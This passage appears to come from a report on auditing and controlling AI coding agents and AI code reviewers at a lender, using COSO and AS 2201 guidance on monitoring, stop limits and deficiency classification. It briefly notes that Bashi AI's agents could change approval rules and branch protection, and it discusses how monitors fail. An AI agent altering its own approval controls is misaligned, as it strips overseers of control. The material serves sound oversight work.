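Many companies use a model that runs on the supplier's computers. If the supplier releases a new version under a new name, the lender can test it before switching. But the supplier might also update the model without changing its name, and the lender's code, prompt and settings would then look unchanged. COSO warns that AI systems can change without visible notice. It recommends reassessing the risk before a significant change affects operations, and suggests that companies may need to have suppliers notify them of changes or to verify changes independently.

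The lender remains responsible to its auditor for the control, and the supplier has duties only under its contract. Whoever agreed to a contract that allows unannounced updates should be responsible for that decision. The reviewer's named owner is responsible for using a fixed version where the supplier offers one. If the supplier gives 60 days' notice that it will retire that version, the owner has that long to test a replacement or return the work to people.

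Auditors already have rules for suppliers whose services form part of a company's information system. These rules would probably cover a model that posts payments to loans. It's less clear whether they cover a model that only reviews code, since the company's transactions never pass through it. If the rules apply and the report on the supplier's controls covers a period that ended well before year-end, AS 2201 requires the auditor to ask management what has changed since. Depending on the risk, the auditor may also contact the supplier through the company, ask the supplier's auditor for further tests, or visit the supplier to carry them out.

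A clean report on the supplier might show that the supplier tests and approves new model versions, but not how well a version reviews changes to the lender's interest program. The lender has to test that itself. AS 2201 gives the example of a company that independently repeats some of a supplier's work, and the lender could do this by having developers review some of the changes the model has passed.

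The lender can also watch for unannounced updates by giving the model the same planted faults every day. One different answer proves little, because the model's answers vary anyway, but a sudden drop in the number of faults it catches should prompt a call to the supplier. In another of COSO's illustrative cases, a supplier's update made a tool worse at reading scanned contracts. The company returned to the old version within 24 hours of noticing, but it noticed through a quarterly check, so the tool could have been misreading contracts for up to three months. A daily test would leave the lender with far fewer changes to review again.

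## Continuous oversight and what counts as failure

A daily test with planted faults protects the lender only if someone reads the result and can stop the AI reviewer when it performs badly. Continuous oversight means ongoing supervision of the system that makes the changes, with limits, alerts, people who must act on them, and records showing that they did. Auditors worked on continuous oversight long before agents wrote code, and their terms for it differ mainly in who has to act.

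### Monitoring, auditing and assurance

*Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a 2025 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), defines continuous monitoring as management's ongoing review of whether controls work. Continuous auditing is the internal auditors' own ongoing assessment of risks and controls, using software. Internal auditors can give the board continuous assurance by combining their continuous auditing with tests of management's monitoring.

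At the lender, the head of loan accounting does the monitoring. Each morning she checks how many planted faults the AI reviewer caught, and she halts releases if it caught too few. Internal audit does continuous auditing by running its own checks on the same changes. It then provides continuous assurance by giving the board an opinion on whether the controls over those changes work.

Outside accountants have used the terms differently. *Continuous Auditing* (Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi, 2018) reprints a 1999 definition from the Canadian and American accounting institutes, in which a continuous audit lets independent auditors give written assurance through a series of reports, each issued at almost the same time as the events it covers or shortly afterward. Under either usage, assurance is a conclusion that an auditor has to take responsibility for, so a software product can't supply it.

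A dashboard becomes part of monitoring only when a manager must respond to it, and part of an audit only when an auditor uses it to reach a conclusion. Suppose a dashboard shows that the AI reviewer's catch rate fell from 98% to 60% on Tuesday. If nobody is assigned to watch it, or the person watching can't stop a release, Wednesday's changes go out as usual.

Continuous checks can run at intervals. The previous edition of the guide, the IIA's *Continuous Auditing* (2015), ties their frequency to the risk, the business cycle and how closely management already monitors the control. It suggests looking for duplicate invoices daily but analyzing purchase cards monthly. For changes to automated controls, it suggests following the IT department's release cycle, because such changes tend to be infrequent. At a company that releases hundreds of changes a day, the same reasoning calls for checks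 at least daily.

### From AT&T to Siemens

In *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (1989, reprinted 2018), Groomer and Murthy proposed building audit code into a company's programs to capture information that mattered to auditors while the programs ran, so that auditors didn't have to reconstruct it months later. In *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991), Vasarhelyi and Halper described a working system that AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for AT&T's internal auditors. It compared figures from a large billing system's reports with standards and raised an alarm when they differed too much. The auditors came to rely on its exception reports but still asked to keep the source reports for their traditional audits.

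A later project at the engineering company Siemens is more relevant to AI-generated changes. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers built a trial tool that compared the control settings in Siemens's business software with an approved baseline every night and alerted auditors to any difference. Under the original audit plan, auditors had reviewed each system only every 18 to 24 months. Follow-up work suggested that software could check about 62% of the controls this way. The lender could run the same nightly comparison on its approval rules and branch protection, which Bashi AI's agents had been able to change.

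Such systems produce what Chan and colleagues call an audit by exception, in which the auditor assumes that the controls are working if the system raises no exception. This assumption is reasonable when the monitor compares one setting with another. It is much weaker when the monitor has to detect a wrong interest calculation, because the monitor also raises no exception when it fails to interpret the code.

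### Principle 16 and COSO's five approaches

Principle 16 of the COSO framework requires an organization to conduct ongoing evaluations of its internal control, separate evaluations or both. Ongoing evaluations are part of daily work, while separate evaluations are done periodically, usually by people who don't operate the control.

COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI recommends both, because ongoing measurements may not reveal a gradual loss of accuracy. If the AI reviewer gets slightly worse each week, no single day looks alarming. A separate evaluation might test it on past and hypothetical changes, have independent people challenge its verdicts, or simulate an attack. The guidance also lists five approaches to controlling AI, which it presents as emerging practice rather than requirements:

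| Approach | What the lender could do | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Have developers review 25 random changes a day | Faults in changes outside the sample |
| Performance testing | Give the AI reviewer 60 planted faults | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant |
| Comparison across models | Have another supplier's model review the same changes, or recalculate interest with a fixed program | Mistakes that both methods share |
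| Data monitoring | Watch for a sudden shift in the share of changes that pass | A fault that leaves the totals looking normal |
| Third-party validation | Hire an outside firm to test the AI reviewer | Anything that changes after the firm has finished |

COSO places these approaches under control activities, but most of them can also serve as monitoring. A developer who reviews a change before release and can block it is operating a control, while one who reviews 25 released changes to find out how well the AI reviewer performs is monitoring that reviewer. The lender should record whether it intends a review as a control or as monitoring, because a monitoring review does not approve the changes it covers.

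### COSO's reconciliation agent

In COSO's example of an agent acting within limits, an accounting agent reconciles records, for instance by matching incoming payments to invoices. It posts a match automatically only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match triggers no policy exception. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to decide.

The word "validated" matters because a model's 95% confidence doesn't mean that it is right 95% of the time. A company can measure the actual error rate by running the agent on past items whose correct matches are known. Suppose that 8,000 matches score above 95% and 16 of them are wrong, an error rate of 0.2%. Another 1,000 score between 90% and 95%, and 30 of those are wrong, an error rate of 3%. Lowering the threshold to 90% would raise the overall error rate only to about 0.5%, even though the extra matches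 are wrong 15 times as often as the others. COSO lists "threshold creep" among the risks, and a few such steps, each apparently harmless, would remove most of the human review.

The company looks for problems by tracking how often people reverse or override the agent's postings and how long exceptions wait in the queue, and by repeating some reconciliations by hand. The queue needs watching because an agent can fail by being too cautious. In another of COSO's examples, a wrong currency setting caused an AI system to flag matches as exceptions at month-end, and the company closed its books two days late. It then had software check the currency rates each morning.

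### The same design for a coding agent

The lender's coding agent could work under a similar rule. It may merge a change without human review if the change touches only permitted files, the AI reviewer passes it and the required tests pass. All other changes go to a developer, with the reviewer's findings attached. The lender then sets limits on the whole system, as in this invented example:

| Measure | Limit | What happens |
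|---|---|---|
| Planted faults missed, out of 60 a day | 4 | Alert |
| Planted faults missed, out of 60 a day | 7 | Merging stops |
| Serious faults in 25 random changes | 1 | Alert and a search for similar changes |
| Difference between posted and recalculated interest | $10,000 a night | Alert, and releases to the interest program stop |
| Share of changes that skip human review | Outside 80% to 90% | Alert |
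| Approval settings that differ from the baseline | Any | Merging stops |
| Alert that nobody has acknowledged | 30 minutes | Merging stops |

The limits on missed planted faults have to allow for chance. Suppose the reviewer normally catches 98% of planted faults and its misses are independent. It will miss four or more of the 60 on about 3% of days, so the lender can expect one false alarm a month. It will miss seven or more by chance only about once in 5,000 days. If an update cuts its catch rate to 85%, the chance that merging stops on the first day is about 82%.

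In one of COSO's examples, a company retrains its forecasting model or returns to the old version only after forecasts have missed the actual results by too much for two periods in a row. This reduces false alarms and may suit a monthly forecast. But for an agent that makes 500 changes a day, waiting for a second bad day could mean 500 more changes to recheck.

Each alert goes to a named responder, such as the engineer on call that week, who has a named deputy. The responder must understand the alert and have the authority to stop the agent without asking the team whose changes are waiting. The head of loan accounting owns the control and approves the limits for the interest program. Restarting the agent requires her agreement, the agreement of someone outside the development team, and a passing test.

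A stop rule also needs a plan for the work it holds up. People can't properly review all 500 daily changes, so the lender has to decide beforehand which ones can wait. If every stop halted the whole company, managers would press the responder not to stop releases. If an alert concerns only the interest program, the lender can stop releases to that program and let changes to the help pages continue. Stopping releases doesn't fix faults already in the live system, so the responder also has to find the changes that the reviewer passed since its last good test and have people check the important ones.

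For each alert, the lender records the limit in force, the time, the responder's decision and reason, the changes affected, and the test that allowed a restart. COSO recommends a similar remediation log, covering the cause of a problem, the correction and the follow-up tests. The lender also needs evidence from days without alerts. An empty list of alerts could mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitor was off, so the monitor should record every run, and someone should occasionally trigger an alert on purpose to see whether the responder answers.

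### Five objections

A monitor may share the errors of the system it watches, just as a second AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the first. COSO recommends using independent models, but it doesn't explain how a company would show that two models are independent. The lender's nightly recalculation is a better safeguard, provided that loan accounting staff enter the contract terms themselves. If they copy the terms from the agent's summary, the recalculation will repeat the agent's mistake. A change in data format can also make a monitor fail. In one of COSO's examples, an AI system that looked for duplicate suppliers stopped finding them when new records used a local currency format.

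Measures can also lose their value once people's pay or workload depends on them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Putting new COSO GenAI internal controls guidance into practice*, by Steele, Kovesdy and Hittner of the audit and consulting firm Deloitte, recommends watching override rates to spot a model that is getting worse. A low override rate is good news only if people feel free to override. If managers treat each override as a delay, the rate will fall whether or not the model improves. COSO's advice to tie performance objectives to AI results adds to this pressure. Companies can limit the problem by pairing measures, so that a falling override rate prompts a closer look at a random sample, and by keeping some planted faults secret from the team they test.

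Another objection is that monitoring finds harm after it has happened. The number of suspect changes is roughly the number made per day multiplied by the delay before detection, in days. At 500 changes a day, a daily test can leave 500 suspect changes, while an hourly test leaves about 21. The lender can reduce the damage further by releasing a new interest calculation to 1% of loans first. But if a faulty access rule exposes customer records, someone may copy them within minutes, and reversing the rule doesn't bring them back. Monitoring is therefore a good substitute for prior human review only where the company can detect the harm quickly and undo it.

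Alerts that nobody acts on are a familiar failure. In 2013, security software at the US retailer Target raised alarms while hackers were preparing to steal 40 million card numbers, and the company didn't act in time. More alerts can make this worse. One measure with a 3% daily false alarm rate produces a false alarm about once a month, but 40 such measures would produce more than one a day. COSO warns of "alert fatigue" and recommends that any rule for suppressing alerts expire on a set date. It also suggests tracking how long people take to close a case. The lender's 30-minute rule goes further by stopping the agent when an alert is ignored.

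The last objection concerns independence. Chan and colleagues describe a large South American bank whose internal auditors tracked 18 indicators across more than 1,400 branches and emailed regional managers about some of the exceptions. If managers come to depend on those emails, the auditors are operating a control that they should be testing. The IIA's 2015 guide lets auditors hand their techniques over to management but warns them not to take ownership of the monitoring. AT&T did something similar, building a separate system for managers on the technology its auditors already used.

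Every audit works partly as a control, since it deters misconduct and catches some errors, but the duty to act still marks a usable boundary between audits and controls. Internal auditors may build the nightly comparison of approval settings if a manager has to respond to its alerts and the auditors later test whether the manager did. The rule is stricter for the outside auditor. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, an auditor's procedures are not part of the company's internal control, and management must state in writing that it didn't base its assessment on them. If the outside auditor's software finds a faulty change, the lender can't claim that its own controls caught it.

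### How often internal auditors test AI

*AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 90% of internal audit functions use AI, but only 77% include AI assessments in their audit plans. Probably fewer than 77% test AI controls, because an assessment may only confirm that the company has a policy. *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) states that most organizations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works. Internal auditors often find errors in AI output only after it has reached the board, a regulator or the public.

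Few companies seem ready to oversee agents. Steele and colleagues cite figures showing that 25% of organizations have a fully implemented AI governance program and 21% have a mature governance model for autonomous agents. Deloitte sells advice on such programs, and "mature" is subjective, but the gap between 21% and 77% is wide enough to suggest that many audit plans cover AI at companies that haven't yet settled how to control their agents. *More Internal Audit Teams Are Embracing AI* (Bramwell, 2026) describes an Optro report that found growing adoption among internal auditors and concern that the profession may be falling behind. None of these findings measures how many teams test controls over AI-generated changes.

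### Deficiency, significant deficiency and material weakness

When monitoring or an audit finds that a financial control has failed, AS 2201 classifies the failure by severity. A deficiency exists when a control's design or operation doesn't allow management or employees, doing their normal work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement won't be prevented or detected in time. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but deserves the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting.

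The severity of a control deficiency depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large it could be, regardless of whether one has occurred. The auditor need not put a percentage on the likelihood. Deficiencies that affect the same account have to be considered together. For example, an AI reviewer that lacks the loan contracts and an unfilled monitoring post might each be tolerable alone but together amount to a material weakness.

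A deficiency's category determines whom the auditor must tell. The auditor must send written reports of material weaknesses to management and the audit committee, of significant deficiencies to the audit committee, and of lesser deficiencies to management. After sending a report on lesser deficiencies, the auditor also informs the audit committee that management has received it. The auditor doesn't have to search for anything less severe than a material weakness, so a company can receive a clean opinion despite many smaller faults in how it controls its agents.

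### Classifying one faulty change

Suppose the lender has a loan product with $6 billion outstanding at about 6%, which earns $360 million a year, and the auditor regards $5 million as material. The lender lets its AI reviewer clear changes to the interest program without a human reviewer. The coding agent then writes a change that applies each quarter's rate a day early, and the reviewer passes it because nobody has given it the loan contracts. If the rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point, the lender records about $41,000 too much interest:

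$6 billion × 0.0025 ÷ 365 ≈ $41,000

The error is far smaller than $5 million, but the auditor must consider what other errors the same gap could allow. A reviewer without the contracts could also approve a rate that is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, which would misstate a year's interest by $6 million. This is a deficiency in design because the review would miss such errors even if the reviewer did it exactly as the lender intended.

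The classification then depends on what other controls would catch. AS 2201 lets a compensating control reduce the severity only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. Three versions of the lender's controls give different results:

| Compensating control | Error that could go unnoticed in a year | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| None | More than $5 million | Material weakness |
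| Monthly comparison with a forecast, with staff investigating differences above 2% | $7.2 million | Material weakness |
| Nightly recalculation, with staff investigating differences above $10,000 | $3.65 million | Deficiency or significant deficiency |

The monthly comparison fails because 2% of a month's $30 million in interest is $600,000, and an error just below that could recur for 12 months. The nightly recalculation would flag the $41,000 error on the first night, and it would also flag the wrong rate, which adds about $16,000 a night. An error just under $10,000 could still recur every night for a year, but the total would stay below $5 million. But with three products of this size and a separate $10,000 limit for each, undetected errors could reach almost $11 million a year.

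The recalculation counts only if it works, so the auditor has to test it, including whether staff investigated the differences it found. Even if it works, the audit committee would probably want to know that an AI reviewer had been clearing changes to the interest program without seeing the contracts, which is a good reason to call the deficiency significant.

Timing also matters because the opinion concerns a single date. If the lender supplies the contracts in September, early enough for the auditor to test the new control, the old weakness need not lead to an adverse opinion. An immediate fix does not prevent an adverse opinion if the lender discovers in January that a material weakness existed on December 31.

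Principle 17 covers what the company does with such a finding. Under COSO's guidance, management evaluates its severity, cause and scope, then tells the people who must correct it. Possible causes include prompts, configuration, data quality, document retrieval and changes by a supplier. Here the cause is a missing document, so switching to a better model would help little. The owner should supply the contracts, check earlier changes that depended on them, and add the fault to the planted tests. For a deficiency with material impact, the guidance calls for a report to governance bodies with a plan and a deadline.

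### Tolerance ranges and the year-end opinion

COSO suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may need to change, because generative AI doesn't give the same answer every time. A company would set acceptable ranges for several measures, such as accuracy, data leakage, bias, explainability, security and how fast the model changes, instead of passing or failing a system on one measure.

Accepting a stated range of misses from an AI reviewer is less of a break with audit practice than it sounds. AS 2201 already allows an effective control to have some deviations, and an AI reviewer that misses one planted fault in 60 may still be good enough. A rule that required perfection would fail every model and most human reviewers. A stated range would at least make the company decide beforehand how many misses it will accept.

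But the auditor's opinion on ICFR is still either that the controls are effective or that they are not, and a single material weakness makes them ineffective. A tolerance range therefore has to be tied to a possible misstatement in the accounts. If 1% of 500 daily changes are faulty and the reviewer catches 95% of those, one faulty change gets through every four days, or about 90 a year. The auditor would not be concerned if all 90 were spelling mistakes on the help pages, but might be if even one were in the interest program. The lender needs a separate range for each important group of changes, with a dollar limit where the changes affect the accounts.

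A good score on one measure shouldn't make up for a bad score on another. High accuracy, for example, doesn't make up for leaking customer records. Results also have to stay within the accepted ranges over time. Steele and colleagues describe a shift from assurance at a single point in time to ongoing monitoring, but the law still requires an assessment as of year-end. Daily results can support that assessment, which needs more evidence than a good result on December 31.

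Tolerance ranges are most useful for judging whether a variable control works, and the auditor then takes that judgment into account in a yes-or-no opinion. The ranges are easy to abuse if the company can change them after a bad result. If the AI reviewer starts missing five planted faults a day in November and the lender responds by raising the alert limit from four to six, the alerts will stop but the reviewer will be no better. The auditor should keep judging the reviewer against the old limit unless the owner can show, from the size of the errors that might get through, that the new limit is safe.
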